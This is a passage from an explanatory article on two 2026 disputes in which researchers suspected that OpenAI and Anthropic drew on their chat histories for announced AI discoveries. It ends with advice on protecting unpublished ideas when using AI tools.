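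Another mathematician, Andreas Thom of TU Dresden, had made a similar complaint. He had spent months discussing his work on a problem in group theory with ChatGPT. On 1 August OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved a major problem in the field using the approach Thom had been taking, although most researchers preferred a different one. Thom asked two OpenAI researchers whether his conversations had entered the training data and whether the system could look them up. He received a one-line reply that this had not happened. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that he now considers the reply misleading because it dealt only with direct access. He had turned off the setting that allows training on his chats in late June, but the change did not cover earlier chats. Thom does not claim to have proof, and OpenAI had not publicly responded by 10 September.

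### The enzyme dispute

Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic faced a similar question. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They noticed a known enzyme beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

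Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. They had not published this work but had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts about it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that he worried Anthropic had used the information to train later models. Anthropic said that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

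Mestre called the two results "essentially the same finding", according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he can't show that it did. He thinks a likelier explanation is that people guided the search more than "autonomous discovery" implies. Anthropic's technical report partly supports him. It says the search ran without human intervention, but the authors directed the later analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code.

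Independent rediscovery is a plausible explanation here too. The enzyme was already in the literature, anyone could search the database, and the bioengineer Seth Shipman told the *New York Times* that "Many of us know about these systems." If several laboratories had noticed the system, a search of more than 200,000 related enzymes could well turn it up without using anyone's chats. Outsiders can't compare the two findings properly until Mestre publishes his. By then, doubters may suspect that he adjusted his account to match Anthropic's. A fingerprint of his dissertation drafts from 2025 would have removed that suspicion, though it would not show whether Anthropic had learned anything from them.

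### Developing a secret idea with an AI tool

Neither dispute has produced evidence that a company took an idea from a customer's chats. But the customers could not check, and had to rely on statements from companies competing with them. Someone with a secret idea about AI would be in a worse position than Buckmaster or Mestre, because the company that runs the tool is one of the few organisations able to use the idea at full scale.

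An idea shared in a chat could reach the developer if an employee reads the conversation, perhaps during a safety review, or if the company uses it to train a later model. That model might then be a little more likely to suggest the same approach to the company's researchers or to other customers. Training would be harder to detect, since even the company might not know why the model suggested an approach.

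Account settings reduce these risks. OpenAI says that by default it does not train on what its enterprise customers type or receive, and people with personal accounts can opt out, as Axios explained. Terms vary between products and plans, so a person needs to check those for their tool before the first prompt, because, as Thom's case shows, opting out later is not enough. Users can't verify that a company follows its settings, so a downloadable model on the person's own computer is still the safest choice, even if it is less capable.

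Someone who can accept a small risk of a leak can weigh using a commercial tool as they would weigh consulting a human reviewer. On the confident holder's figures, a 1% chance of a leak means an expected loss of about two days. That risk might be worth taking for help with a decisive experiment, but not just for praise.

Anyone who does use such a tool is safer publishing a fingerprint of the idea first. Otherwise, if the company later announces the same thing, the best dated record of who had it may be a chat history on the company's servers. Despite Anthropic's denial, Mestre is giving up Claude altogether rather than take that chance again, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).
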